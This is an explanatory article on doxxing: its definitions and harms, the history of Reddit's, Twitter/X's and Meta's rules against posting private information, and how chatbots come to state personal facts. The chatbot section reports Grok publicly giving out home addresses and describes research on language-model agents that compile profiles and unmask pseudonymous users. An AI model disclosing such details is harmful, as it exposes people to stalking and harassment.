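# Platform rules against doxxing and what they teach about chatbots and personal information

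## What is doxxing, and how do platforms police it?

Doxxing (also spelled "doxing") is publishing information that identifies or locates a person without that person's consent, typically a home address, a phone number, a workplace or the legal name behind a pseudonym. Douglas (2016), in *Doxing*, traces the word to the outlaw hacker culture of the 1990s, where "dropping dox" (documents) on somebody who prized anonymity was a form of revenge. The large social platforms now ban doxxing, each with its own wording. Chatbots that reply publicly on those platforms raise a new version of the problem, because the platform's own software generates the text.

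Definitions of doxxing disagree about malice. Dubravka Šimonović, then the UN's expert on violence against women, defined it in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on violence against women* (2018) as publishing private information online "with malicious intent", usually with a hint that the victim is soliciting sex. A wider gloss follows in brackets: researching and broadcasting identifying information without consent, only "sometimes" in order to expose a woman to harassment. The Oversight Board's *Policy Advisory Opinion 2021-01 on the Sharing of Private Residential Information* cites that paragraph but leads with the wider idea, "revealing identifying information about someone online", and treats malicious release as one case of it. (The Board is a body that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company;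 its policy advice does not.)

The wider version suits a platform better. A moderator looking at a street address can rarely tell why somebody posted it, and a stalker can use the address just as easily if the poster meant no harm. But the wider version also catches people with good reasons for posting, such as a reporter naming a fraudster, so a platform that adopts it will need exceptions.

### Locating, naming and compiling

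Doxxing covers several acts that do different kinds of damage. Douglas calls one of them "targeting" doxxing, which means revealing where someone lives or works, so that a stranger can find them in person. His example is the Nuremberg Files, a website that began in 1997 and listed the names and personal details of American doctors who performed abortions, as well as details of their families. Some of this information, such as clinic addresses, was already public, but the site's makers turned it into a threat by presenting it in a way that encouraged harassment. Douglas argues that nothing justifies targeting doxxing, because it deliberately raises the risk of physical harm.

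Naming an anonymous person is a different act, and Douglas is more forgiving of it. After the blog Gawker named the Reddit moderator behind forums full of voyeuristic photographs of women and girls, the man lost his job. Douglas thinks such an exposure can be permissible if it reveals wrongdoing that affects the public and discloses no more than necessary. But naming someone also makes them easier to locate, because people can use a legal name to search public records. The identification can also be wrong. *Newsweek* identified a man as the creator of Bitcoin, which he has consistently denied.

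(Douglas has one more type, "delegitimizing" doxing, which means releasing intimate material to wreck someone's credibility. It shades into harassment and the abuse of intimate images.)

Douglas calls compiling scattered facts into a profile building a "dossier", and briefly discusses it as something separate from his types of doxing. He observed in 2016 that the internet had let anyone with the desire and the time build one. Most of that time is no longer needed. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and had it assemble profiles of real people from public traces. It achieved over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for under $3 a person. Their threat model assumes a stranger who starts with a full name and an affiliation, like those shown on Google Scholar. Academics leave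 a longer public trail than most people, so the results may not hold for everybody. Even so, compiling should now have its own place on the list.

### Why a fact that anyone could find still does harm

People who post someone's address often defend themselves by pointing out that it was already public. The best-known answer to this defense comes from a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court ruling about criminal records. Reporters had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal-history summary, of a man whose company held defense contracts. The Court ruled that the government could withhold it, even though much of the information in such a summary is in courthouse files that anyone may read. The justices saw a vast difference between records that a diligent searcher might find in archives across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

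The justices used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get from the effort it takes to find information about them, which the summary destroys. The case turned on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release. The ruling therefore gives nobody a claim against a website, though its reasoning applies more broadly.

People-search sites remove this effort. They are a kind of data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Justin Sherman (2026) compares two ways of getting the same record. To get a paper file, the searcher has to know roughly where the person lives, go to a government building, fill in whatever the clerk requires and perhaps wait. A people-search site requires only a name, maybe an approximate age, and a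 few dollars or even cents. Sellers rarely do any serious checks on buyers.

*Brokered Abuse* (2024), a law chapter on data brokers, reports that a broker's profile can include a person's aliases, past addresses, phone numbers, relatives, employers and people who share the home. The chapter also describes legitimate uses for the sites, such as tracing heirs and lost relatives or learning that an acquaintance is under a restraining order. But getting out of the databases is miserable work because there are thousands of them, each requires a separate request, and brokers keep adding data, so a removed record can come back.

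Posting personal information on social media can expose it to a larger audience, which raises the risk of harm. Public records "still require resources and effort" to reach, as the Oversight Board put it, whereas a post can spread much further and faster. A handful of people might see an address in a county ledger in a year, mostly because they are interested in the property. If an angry viral post includes the same address, thousands of people interested in the resident might see it.

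A second idea, contextual integrity, concerns people's expectations about how information is shared, whereas practical obscurity concerns the effort needed to find it. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that information carries the norms of the setting it came from, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. She argued that sorting facts into "public" and "private" misses what people object to. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2007) gives these norms three elements: the type of information, the actors (sender, recipient and subject), and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves, such as confidentiality or consent.

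Her example is a toll booth. A collector who takes cash soon forgets a passing car, while an electronic tag records the same trip in a permanent database tied to a credit card. The driver was in plain view both times. A home address works the same way. People readily give theirs to friends, the post office and the tax authority. When a stranger posts it in a thread of people who are furious with the resident, the address is the same, but the sender, the audience and the terms of sharing are different.

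Obscurity and contextual integrity usually support the same conclusion, but they diverge as searching gets cheaper. If obscurity were the only protection, a $3 profile would leave very little to protect, and a platform could fairly reply that one more copy of an address added nothing. Contextual integrity would still apply, because the norm about who should receive an address does not depend on how long the address takes to find. Nissenbaum concedes, however, that this approach favors existing practice and gives less guidance in new settings where norms have not settled. She had web search in mind, and a chatbot replying in a public argument is an even newer setting.

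### The harm, and who suffers it

The harms that an exposed address makes possible range from nuisance to killing. Douglas describes unwanted deliveries, including a pizza that arrived in the name of an accused murderer whom the recipient knew. He also describes harassers who impersonate a woman online and invite strangers to assault her. In "swatting", a hoaxer reports violence at the victim's address, and armed police arrive. The Oversight Board also lists job loss, isolation and self-censorship, and notes that the danger extends to family members, housemates and neighbors.

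The worst documented cases involve data brokers. *Brokered Abuse* describes how a stalker paid a broker $109 for Amy Boyer's work address, then shot her dead there. In 2013 another stalker bought a judge's home address for less than $2 and later fired into the house, missing the judge's head by 1.6 inches. Both men bought the addresses privately, so strictly these are not cases of doxxing. But they show that disclosing an address to one person can get someone killed, which matters for any system that gives out addresses on request, whether publicly or privately.

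The sources agree on who suffers most from doxxing, but the supporting data are limited. The Board writes that doxxing "may" disproportionately affect women, children, LGBTQIA+ people, racial, religious and political minorities, journalists and human rights defenders. Sherman, writing about abusers who use data brokers, says this abuse mostly affects women, and he sees the same tactic spreading to political violence against public servants.

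The UN Human Rights Council report gives figures for online abuse in general, but none for doxxing alone. In one estimate, 23% of women had experienced online abuse or harassment at least once. Research published in India found that 28% of women who had suffered such abuse deliberately reduced their online presence. Women make up 90% of the victims when someone distributes intimate images without consent. It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern for doxxing, since it often accompanies these other abuses, but that is an inference.

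People in power can be doxxed too. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, doxxers targeted public officials, among other groups, and mass harassment of the officials and their families followed.

### What happens to a reported post

Suppose someone posts a former partner's street address on Facebook and invites readers to visit. Meta described its procedure for handling such posts to the Oversight Board in 2021, and the order of the steps is a fair guide to how a large platform polices doxxing.

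The company first has to learn of the post, through a user's report or a flag from a classifier, which is software that identifies likely violations. In 2021 Meta had no classifier for private information. Tools built to catch other violations sometimes picked up such posts, but most removals began with a report, so someone usually had to see the address before Meta removed it.

Next, a reviewer, who may be an outside contractor, compares the post with the written policy and leaves it up or removes it. Removal normally results in a strike, a recorded violation that can lead to limits on the account. Meta gave ordinary strikes for privacy violations, but the Board wanted temporary suspensions when someone's sharing of a home address was clearly malicious and created a risk of violence or harassment.

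A reviewer who sees an "immediate risk of harm" escalates the post to a specialist team inside the company that works with law enforcement. The person who posted the address can appeal its removal, and a few disputes go on to the Oversight Board.

This sequence has two weaknesses. It starts after publication, and the Board found the harms "very difficult to remedy" once the information is out. It also serves account holders better than the people they expose, who may not use the platform. The Board asked Meta to create a channel for doxxing victims that non-users could also use.

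### How a chatbot comes to state a personal fact

An in-feed chatbot is built into a social platform, where users can call it from a post and it can answer publicly. Grok, on X, is the prominent example. A user tags it in a thread, and it replies there for everyone to read. Other platforms have added AI search or assistants. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large social platforms with such features and found that half explicitly use people's posts as material for their models' answers.

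A chatbot can recall a personal fact, retrieve it or infer it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) draw much the same distinction in *Position*, where they describe a model as working like a data store, a search engine or an inference engine.

Recall means reproducing something from the training data, the mass of web text from which the model learned. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from such data. They gave an open model, Pythia-6.9b, the words that came just before each one in the original document, and it completed 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest model in the family completed 2.7%, and the rate rose with both model size and length of training. A user in a comment thread will seldom have the exact preceding text, and the test did not cover home addresses. The test shows that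 recall happens but gives little indication of how often an ordinary question would trigger it.

Retrieval means fetching web pages or posts while composing the answer. The chatbot doesn't need to have memorized anything about a person if it can read a page about them, such as a listing on a people-search site. Grok has given out home addresses that it attributed in part to a data broker. Retrieval also turns up details that a human searcher would miss. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment embedded in a web page's code. This matters because many password-recovery questions are about a pet's name. Researchers have mostly studied other privacy problems. Of the 1,322 AI privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li surveyed, 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting users' own chats.

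Inference means working out a fact that no source states. Chen and colleagues repeat an example in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the commute, grumbles about a price, and recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model can conclude from those remarks that the writer is a woman in her late forties living in Melbourne. Models can also use inference to identify the person behind a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports using only publicly available models to link pseudonymous accounts to real identities at scale, with better results than older methods. The paper expresses doubt that AI companies can block this, because each step looks like harmless summarizing, searching or ranking.

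What a victim can do depends on how a chatbot gets the information. Getting a people-search listing taken down removes one page that a chatbot might retrieve, but Chen and colleagues found that AI tools still surfaced phone numbers after people had deleted the original posts. Victims can't remove text that a model has memorized, which is why Subramani and colleagues want developers to filter out personal details before training. A chatbot may also infer personal details from a few ordinary remarks that the person had no reason to think of as private, in which case there may be no listing to take down or phone number to filter.

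## How did the bans on posting private information begin and change?

Reddit and Twitter both banned posting private information when they banned very little else. Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which users create and volunteer moderators run. In the early years the company's staff, known as admins, seldom stepped in. In July 2011 Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, defended keeping forums such as r/jailbait, which collected sexualized pictures of underage girls, as something a free speech site had to tolerate. "We're a free speech site with very few exceptions (mostly personal info)", he wrote, in a message that Alfonso quotes in *Reddit bans infamous forum about beating women*.

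By April 2013 Reddit had five site-wide rules, which Hern (2013) listed in *Reddit matures, and apologises*. Three dealt with spam, vote cheating and breaking the site. The other two were "Don't post personal information" and a recently tightened ban on sexually suggestive content featuring minors. Hate speech was not on the list.

### The witch hunts behind Reddit's rule

Reddit had this odd priority because its users had a habit of hunting people down. In a statement that The Escapist quoted, Martin later explained that Reddit wrote the rule to deal with "vindictive Internet witch hunts". The Daily Dot described several of these hunts. In one, a user offered to give away about $8,000 worth of video game codes he had received free through work. Other people dug up his personal details, tried to blackmail him and called his workplace hundreds of times in a single day, and he lost his job.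 In another, users decided that a games company had damaged a man's replica *Jurassic Park* jeep, and people at the company received death threats.

The rule started as a practical response to mobs and didn't depend on any theory of privacy. It applied whether or not the target deserved to be exposed. That worked well enough while the typical victim was a bystander or a generous user, but in October 2012 the person exposed was someone many people thought should be.

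### Violentacrez and the exception for journalism

The moderator in Douglas's Gawker example used the pseudonym Violentacrez. He ran r/jailbait and r/CreepShots, which published suggestive photographs of women taken in public without their knowledge. He lost his job after Gawker reporter Adrian Chen named him.

Moderators responded by blocking links to Gawker in more than 70 subreddits, according to Salon. They could point to Reddit's rule against doxxing, since Chen had doxxed a fellow moderator. Reddit prohibited the practice because "it incites violence and harassment", as HuffPost UK reported in *Reddit CEO Yishan Wong Defends Site's 'Free Speech'*. Moderators were also sincerely afraid that someone would use their own pseudonymous activity to shame them offline, according to Morris in *Doxtober*. Reddit's admins briefly banned links to Chen's article too, before admitting that this was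 a mistake.

Reddit had tolerated forums full of photographs of women who had never agreed to appear there, and now its moderators were invoking privacy to protect the man who ran them. In a memo that soon leaked, Reddit's chief executive, Yishan Wong, conceded to staff and leading moderators that the Gawker ban "is not making Reddit look so good."

Wong's memo is the earliest detailed attempt by either company to define the limits of a doxxing ban. He began with the witch hunts, which he said had led to death threats and lost jobs, sometimes for people who had never heard of Reddit. He called doxxing a "form of violence, rather unique to the internet". But he saw a difficulty, because Reddit could enforce its rules only on its own site, and people used the site largely to share links to the rest of the internet.

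Wong therefore said Reddit would ban both dox posted on the site itself and links to outside pages "trivially or primarily intended for the purposes of doxxing", such as a wiki made up mostly of people's details. He exempted journalism, writing that society had often benefited when an enterprising journalist exposed a bad actor. His definition of journalism was broad enough to include a blog post that a reasonable person would regard as journalism, even if the post linked to one of the banned pages.

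In practice, this meant a Reddit user could not link directly to a page of dox but could link to a news story that linked to it. Readers then reached the information through an article that gave some context, and perhaps an editor had considered whether to include the link. The distinction also meant Reddit did not have to ban links to every news story that named someone.

The weak point was deciding what counts as journalism, which Morris expected Reddit's admins to do case by case. Some moderators thought the memo did far too little to protect users' identities and proposed a week-long strike to show the company what Reddit would be like without them.

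Wong wrote that Reddit would not ban legal content, even if it found the content odious, and he didn't propose removing the forums that had caused the outcry. The company was less defiant in public, telling CNN that it regretted "not taking stronger action sooner" against Violentacrez, according to The Verge's *Reddit balance of power stream* (2012). In 2015, after leaving the company, Wong said he had formalized the free-speech policy because it seemed "the wiser course at the time", as quoted in eTeknix's *Former reddit CEO Prepares Users For the Great Purge*.

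### What the rule missed in Boston

Six months after the memo, Reddit users caused the kind of harm the site's rule was supposed to prevent. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, users set up r/findbostonbombers to identify the attackers from photographs and news reports. Reddit users wrongly named a missing university student, who was later found dead. His family was already searching for him when he was named.

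Martin apologized publicly and admitted that the company had expected this search to differ from the old vindictive hunts, "but the outcome was no different". The searchers' good intentions had not helped the student, which supports a definition of doxxing that doesn't require malice.

It is less obvious what rule would have helped. Martin told reporters that the main thread naming the student was in a different subreddit, so closing r/findbostonbombers would not have protected the student. He also said the vast majority of people involved had done the right thing, and pointed to moderators who removed personal information. Reddit already had the right rule and volunteers were enforcing it, but a false name can spread faster than volunteers can delete it. When a reporter asked Martin about specific policy changes, he replied "we're thinking about it", according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes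 For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*.

### A rule that could close a whole forum

Over the next few years, Reddit also used its ban on posting personal information as grounds to close forums whose ordinary content it had promised to tolerate.

The clearest example of this pattern is r/beatingwomen, a forum that showed women being brutally beaten. Users had protested about it since 2011, but it stayed up because its content broke no rule. In 2014, its moderators posted a user's personal information. Reddit banned them, the forum reinstated them under new accounts, and Reddit shut the forum down. Alfonso reported that replacements called r/beatingwomen2, 3 and 4 appeared almost immediately. The ban on doxxing gave Reddit no basis for objecting to the violence.

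In May 2015 Reddit added a rule against harassment, which it announced in a post titled *Promote ideas, protect people* (Reddit, 2015). The post followed six months of internal review and a survey of more than 15,000 users. The main reason users gave for not recommending the site was that they didn't want to expose their friends to hateful and offensive content. Reddit also said that people were harassing others across several platforms and posting links on Reddit to private information held elsewhere.

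Wong's memo had already dealt with links to pages that existed mainly for doxxing. The 2015 rule focused instead on the behavior of the person posting. Reddit defined harassment as "systematic and/or continued actions to torment or demean someone". The actions also had to be such that a reasonable person would fear for somebody's safety or conclude that Reddit was not a safe place to speak. Victims could include outside links in their reports so that an admin could see the whole campaign, including the parts outside Reddit.

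Reddit's newer rule against systematic or continued harassment closed a gap in the older ban on dox, because a harasser can link to a respectable page that happens to include someone's workplace. The newer rule didn't cover a single link posted once, which is enough for a stalker, so the older ban still had to deal with that case. Heather Wilson, a company spokesperson, seemed to see the two as complementary. In TechNewsWorld's *Reddit Flaps Gums at Harassers*, she described the change as an update to how Reddit applied existing policies.

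Reddit predicted that more than 99.99% of users would notice no immediate difference from the new rule. Less than a month later, it banned five subreddits under the rule, two for attacks on fat people and three for attacks on Black, gay or transgender people. Users quickly posted a list of other abusive subreddits that were still open. Fortune (2015) reported that many saw the choice of which subreddits to ban as arbitrary.

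The personal-information rule attracted less of this argument, since it is easy to check whether a post contains an address. In November 2016 Reddit closed the subreddit devoted to "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory that linked Bill and Hillary Clinton to a secret pedophile ring. Fortune (2016), citing *The Washington Post*, attributed the closure to users posting personal information there. When Reddit shut another political forum a few months later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Reddit bans two 'alt-right' communities* pointed out that doxxing is easier to establish than hate speech, which is very hard to define, and that it can have legal consequences.

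That other forum was r/altright, a gathering place for white nationalists that Reddit banned on February 1, 2017. The notice on the page gave "the proliferation of personal and confidential information" as the reason. The likely trigger was a campaign to identify a masked man who had punched the white nationalist Richard Spencer the month before. The Next Web, in *Reddit drops the ban hammer on popular alt-right subreddits* (2017), reported that one or more users had apparently spread personal information about the man they believed threw the punch.

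A senior moderator of r/altright disputed Reddit's explanation, claiming that the company had banned the forum because it was becoming popular. He told The Daily Beast that his team had enforced stricter standards than Reddit required (*Reddit Bans Alt-Right Group*, 2017). The forum's ban also came two days after Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian published an open letter condemning President Trump's travel ban. Some users replied that he should back up his words by closing the site's racist forums, as Darrow (2017) reported for *Fortune*.

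Reddit could have settled this by describing the violations, but its statement gave no examples of doxxing by the forum, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser noted in *Reddit bans forum for alt-right from its website*. Outsiders therefore have to weigh a plausible violation against suspicious timing. The two are compatible, because a forum can break a rule for months and attract attention only once the founder is under pressure. A general purge of the right seems less likely, because Reddit left the much larger pro-Trump forum r/the_donald open, along with several others.

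### Twitter's single sentence

Twitter published its first rules in January 2009, almost three years after its founding. They were 568 words long, and Motherboard (2016), which traced how they changed over seven years, found a privacy rule among the original headings. In July 2014, the privacy rule was short. Twitter told users not to post other people's "private and confidential information" without their "express authorization and permission", and gave credit card numbers, a street address, and Social Security or other national identity numbers as examples.

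That was the entire rule, with no exception for journalism or for information that was already public, and no distinction between a film star and a private person. Read literally, it would have required a reporter to get a politician's permission before tweeting the address of a mansion the politician had bought with stolen money. A rule like that works only if the company applies it with common sense or hardly applies it. Twitter promised in the same document not to actively monitor what people posted, so somebody had to complain before the company would enforce the rule.

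In July 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, a British activist who had campaigned for Jane Austen to appear on a banknote, received a flood of rape threats on Twitter. So did Stella Creasy, a member of Parliament. To report abuse, users had to find a separate web form and fill it in for each message, although Twitter had long offered a button for reporting spam. After an outcry in the British press, the company added a "Report Abuse" button and 103 words on targeted abuse.

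The button mattered because a rule enforced through complaints can only work as well as the complaint form. It did not change which information counted as private, but it made large numbers of reports easier to send, and some users exploited this eight years later.

### The 2021 ban on private media

On November 30, 2021, Twitter extended its ban on posting private information to cover "private media", meaning photographs and videos of private individuals shared without their consent. Twitter said people were using images to harass, intimidate and identify others, and that this disproportionately affected women, activists, dissidents and members of minority communities. A spokesperson later gave the example of a photograph that revealed a rape victim's identity and circulated widely in a country without suitable privacy laws. Twitter had found no rule under which to remove it.

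The old rule left a gap because it covered only numbers, documents and addresses, and an image can identify someone as surely as a name can. Twitter's existing ban on nonconsensual nudity didn't cover an ordinary photograph of a victim's face either.

Under the new rule, Twitter would remove a picture if the person in it, or an authorized representative, reported that it had been posted without that person's consent. The rule explicitly covered "media that is shared without any explicit abusive content". Twitter made exceptions for public figures, newsworthy events and posts that added value to public discussion, and it promised to consider whether mainstream media were already covering the image.

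Chambers (2021), in *Twitter's new privacy policy was abused in predictable ways, experts say*, reported that Sean Carmitchel, a freelance videographer who covered protests in California, was locked out of his account the day after Twitter announced the policy. The reason was two tweets containing videos of small public demonstrations. One, which Carmitchel called "pretty boring", showed a rally against masks that had ended in a short shouting match.

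Right-wing accounts had urged people to target him. A post on the messaging app Telegram called on followers to abuse the rule by sending mass reports: "We need to get these doxxer accounts shut down!" On Gab, a rival social network, one user boasted of having sent more than 50 reports in a day. Twitter admitted that it had received "a significant amount of coordinated and malicious reports" and that its enforcement teams had made several errors.

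The errors did harm even when Twitter reversed them. To get back into his account, Carmitchel had to delete the two tweets or appeal. He relied on Twitter for his income, so he deleted one and appealed over the other. Twitter restored the second tweet without explaining why, but the first was permanently lost, although it contained the same kind of footage. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that a photographer who has seen colleagues suspended will hesitate before posting the next picture of an extremist, even if appeals usually succeed.

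David Greene, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the abuse "completely predictable", and with hindsight it does seem so. A reviewer can at least recognize an address by its form. But a video of a street protest might show forty people, any of whom could file a report, and the reviewer then has to judge whether that person is a private individual and whether the event is newsworthy. Those terms had no clear definitions, as Li and Webb (2021) complained in *Twitter's new privacy policy is ill-conceived, potentially helping bad actors avoid accountability*, an analysis for the liberal watchdog Media Matters. They also asked what would happen if someone consented and later changed their mind.

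Li and Webb suggested that the rule could arguably have caught even the video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. That reading of the text goes too far, because it is hard to imagine a more newsworthy video. But the exceptions should have protected Carmitchel too, so anyone filming the police had good reason to wonder whether a rushed reviewer would apply them.

Twitter corrected the mistakes it acknowledged and announced an internal review, but it kept the rule. By December 2022 its list of permitted media included eyewitness accounts and "on the ground reports from developing events", a fair description of Carmitchel's videos. That wording gives reviewers clearer guidance than "newsworthy", but it doesn't reduce the number of reports or give reviewers more time to read them.

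### @ElonJet and the live-location rule

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a college student named Jack Sweeney was posting the movements of Musk's private jet on the account @ElonJet. Sweeney used public flight data that almost every aircraft broadcasts through a legally required transponder. Musk had offered him $5,000 in January 2022 to close the account, and Sweeney had refused. On November 6, Musk announced that his commitment to free speech "extends even to not banning the account following my plane", although he considered it a direct risk to his safety.

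On December 14 Twitter banned @ElonJet and Sweeney's own account. It restored @ElonJet that afternoon, then banned it again in the evening. Twitter also rewrote its policy. The Intercept (2022) compared the new page with an archived copy and found that the prohibition on sharing live locations had not been there the day before.

The new clause was stricter than the rest of the policy. Twitter's *Private information and media policy* (2022) banned users from posting a person's travel routes or physical location, "regardless if this information is publicly available". The ban also covered links to such information on other sites. Users could still share other information that was available elsewhere, provided they did so in a non-abusive way. For live locations, the poster's intent made no difference except during a humanitarian crisis or a public event. Twitter would automatically remove any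 account dedicated to sharing someone's live location, but a user who posted a home address for the first time would only be locked out temporarily and told to delete it.

Twitter defined "live" as "real-time and/or same-day information", where the person might still be at the place named. Users could share a location after a reasonable time had passed, or if it was connected with a public event such as a concert or political rally.

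Twitter's safety team explained that when someone shares a live location, "there is an increased risk of physical harm", as quoted in Engadget's *Twitter conveniently reveals a location sharing policy amid Elonjet controversy* (2022). This is true, because an attacker with only an old address has to guess whether the person is there. Delay is also a sensible remedy. Someone who wants to write about how often a billionaire flies can do so just as well the next day, when nobody can use the post to ambush him.

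The rule is a much poorer fit for the case that produced it. @ElonJet followed an aircraft, whether or not Musk was on board. Musk said that a "crazy stalker" had followed a car carrying his young son and climbed onto the hood, but he didn't explain how this incident in Los Angeles was connected to aircraft transponders. Fortune (2022) reported Sweeney's familiar defense that the data was already public and that even the president's plane has a transponder. This defense was stronger here than it is for courthouse records, because aircraft broadcast their positions to anyone with a receiver. @ElonJet added the link to a named man and an audience interested in him.

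The wording also covered far more than jets. The Intercept asked whether a photograph of Times Square would break the rule by revealing the location of every stranger in it. Twitter presumably never intended to ban tourist pictures, but a rule that technically covers millions of harmless posts lets whoever enforces it choose which ones to act on. Elon Musk, whose plane had prompted the rule, had the final say.

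Twitter soon suspended several reporters who had covered the dispute. The suspensions raised the same question that Violentacrez had raised at Reddit, whether a journalist may point to information that a user may not post. Wong had said yes, but Musk had already ruled out links, writing that the ban included "posting links to sites with real-time location info", with no exemption for the press. The backlash continued more than a year later, when The Deep Dive's *Elon Musk Changes X Policy to Protect Antisemitic Cartoonist* contrasted his suspension of journalists with his claims about free expression.

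### StoneToss and the names of anonymous users

That article was about the next dispute, which involved a cartoonist who uses the pseudonym StoneToss. His racist and antisemitic comics often reached millions of views on the site, which Musk had renamed X in July 2023. In March 2024 an antifascist research group, the Anonymous Comrades Collective, posted what it said was his real name. The cartoonist appealed to Musk, and X suspended accounts belonging to journalists and researchers who had shared the group's claim, according to The Deep Dive, which drew on reporting by *Wired*.

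They do not appear to have broken the rules at the time, since the December 2022 policy listed a person's name among the things Twitter did not consider private. The Advocate made the same point when X suspended Alejandra Caraballo, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic and a frequent critic of Musk, after she posted the name.

X changed the text a day after *Wired* reported the suspensions, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk's X Now Bans Revealing the Names of Anonymous Users* (2024). X's *Private Content* (2024) lists "the identity of an anonymous user, such as their name or media depicting them" as protected information, but further down it still includes names among the things X does not regard as private. The two lines are consistent if X allows users to share a name on its own but not to link it to an anonymous account, though the page does not state this distinction.

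Caraballo told The Advocate that Musk was "personally directing Twitter to protect StoneToss". She inferred this because the enforcement looked haphazard, and no one produced an instruction from Musk. It is better established that X suspended people before it wrote the rule they had supposedly broken.

The anonymity clause is defensible as policy. Reddit had treated unmasking a user as doxxing since at least 2012, and protecting a name also helps protect the address it can lead to. The clause applies to a dissident or an abused spouse as much as to a cartoonist. On its policy page, X justifies its whole privacy policy by the "serious safety and security risks" of exposure and gives no separate reason for adding this clause.

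X left out the other half of Wong's position. Its page has public-interest exceptions for photographs and videos of people, but none for naming an anonymous user. A journalist who unmasks an official running a secret propaganda account would have to rely on the clause about information that is publicly available elsewhere, or on X making an exception.

The same page no longer includes the live-location clause, the definition of "live", or the automatic suspension for accounts that track people. Surviving copies of the December 2022 text call the site X, so the clause seems to have remained after the renaming in July 2023 and been removed within the following eight months. X still prohibits posting "home address or physical location information", but this wording covers street addresses, coordinates and other details of places that count as private. A flight between two commercial airports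 would not obviously qualify. Going by the text alone, @ElonJet might be allowed again, unless X judged the account abusive.

There is no sign that the clause has come back. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), an official filing, lists no change to the privacy rule between October 2024 and April 2025. In June 2026 the policy page was still dated March 2024.

### Scandal, or the owner's interest?

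Motherboard attributed the rule changes in Twitter's first seven years to lawsuits or news coverage that threatened the company's business. This explanation fits the 2013 report button very closely. It also fits Wong's memo, which he wrote while the press was mocking Reddit.

Bad publicity explains the timing of companies' rule changes much better than their content, though even the timing has exceptions. Boston was arguably the worst of the scandals, yet Martin had no specific change to announce afterward. No single outrage prompted the 2015 harassment rule, which followed months of review and a large survey. When a scandal did lead to a change, the change could widen or narrow a ban. After the Violentacrez affair, Reddit narrowed its ban by exempting journalism.

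Another explanation is that the rules follow the interests of whoever owns or runs the platform. @ElonJet is a clear example. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, disliked the account and had tried to pay to get rid of it, and Twitter adopted a rule banning it on the day the suspensions began. In 2013, by contrast, women receiving rape threats had to wait for a national outcry before Twitter gave them a button to report abuse.

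The evidence for this explanation is weaker in other cases. According to VentureBeat, Violentacrez had close relationships with Reddit's community managers. That might explain why the admins blocked Chen's article at first, but not why Wong then allowed it. The r/altright ban suited Reddit's co-founder politically, but the company had used the same rule against r/beatingwomen three years earlier, when no founder had written an open letter. The evidence in the StoneToss case is somewhere between weak and strong. Musk's own privacy wasn't at stake, but the person whose privacy was at stake appears to have had influence with him.

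X's rule changes under Musk went beyond what suited him personally. HIIG's *Two years after the takeover* (2024), Adrian Kopps's review of archived versions of the policies, found that X had dropped several rules on misinformation but expanded other rules, including those on child abuse and violent threats. X generally softened its penalties, limiting a post's reach more often than removing it. But it kept suspensions and permanent bans for a few offenses, including privacy violations.

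The two explanations overlap more than they first appear to. Companies change their rules after a scandal because it threatens something their owners care about, usually money or reputation. Under Musk, this happened more directly, because the person who felt threatened could change the rule himself. The resulting rule still addressed real problems, since sharing someone's live location is dangerous and anonymous users need protection. But people who write a rule around one case don't consider how it will apply to others, which is how Twitter ended up with a clause that covered photographs of Times Square.

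In 2025 X introduced a feature that publicly displays where users' accounts are based, usually as a country or region. The anonymity clause did not protect users from this, because it restricts only what they post about one another. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned that the feature could endanger people who rely on anonymity for their security, and reported that X had not told users beforehand that it would share their location data. The group asked X to turn the feature off or let people opt out.

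## What do the rules forbid today?

Meta's doxxing ban has a long list of protected details with exact conditions attached, and a reviewer mostly has to match a post against it. X has a shorter list, and its reviewers also have to consider who posted the information and why. Reddit, YouTube and TikTok have much shorter rules.

### Meta's list

Meta's *Privacy Violations* policy, as in force in November 2026, bans sharing private information or asking for it, whether in the post itself or through a link to another site. It protects personally identifiable information (PII), which here mainly means official numbers and documents such as passports, birth certificates and work permits. It also protects personal contact details, home addresses, medical records, financial records and anything from a hacked source.

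Part of this list makes more sense as a defense against fraud than against stalkers. An early version of Meta's policy covered even private phone numbers and addresses under identity theft, and the current version still reflects that approach. Users may not post their own passport numbers, which wouldn't be doxxing, and a bank account number counts as private only when a PIN or security code appears with it.

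Meta protects medical information only if it clearly comes from medical records or other official documents. Posting a photograph of a neighbor's hospital letter breaks the rule, but posting a rumor that the neighbor is ill does not. Reviewers therefore don't have to find out whether rumors are true.

The rules on home addresses are the most detailed. Meta bans posting another person's full private address, including a building name or a pin on a map. It makes exceptions for the official residences of high-ranking public officials and for posts that promote charitable causes, help find missing people, or help someone contact a business. The resident's consent is not an exception, so the ban, read literally, covers posting a friend's address so that guests can find the friend's birthday party.

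Meta bans a partial address only if someone shares it "in the context of organizing protests or surveillance of the resident". The post must also identify the location by a street, a postal code, a map pin, or a city or neighborhood. A city or neighborhood counts only in cities with fewer than 50,000 residents.

People often mention partial addresses ("my sister lives on Mill Road"), and banning them all would remove a huge number of harmless posts. The same street name is much more dangerous in a post that urges people to gather outside the sister's house, because a crowd that knows the street can find the house. Meta therefore considers the rest of the post when deciding whether a partial address is a violation.

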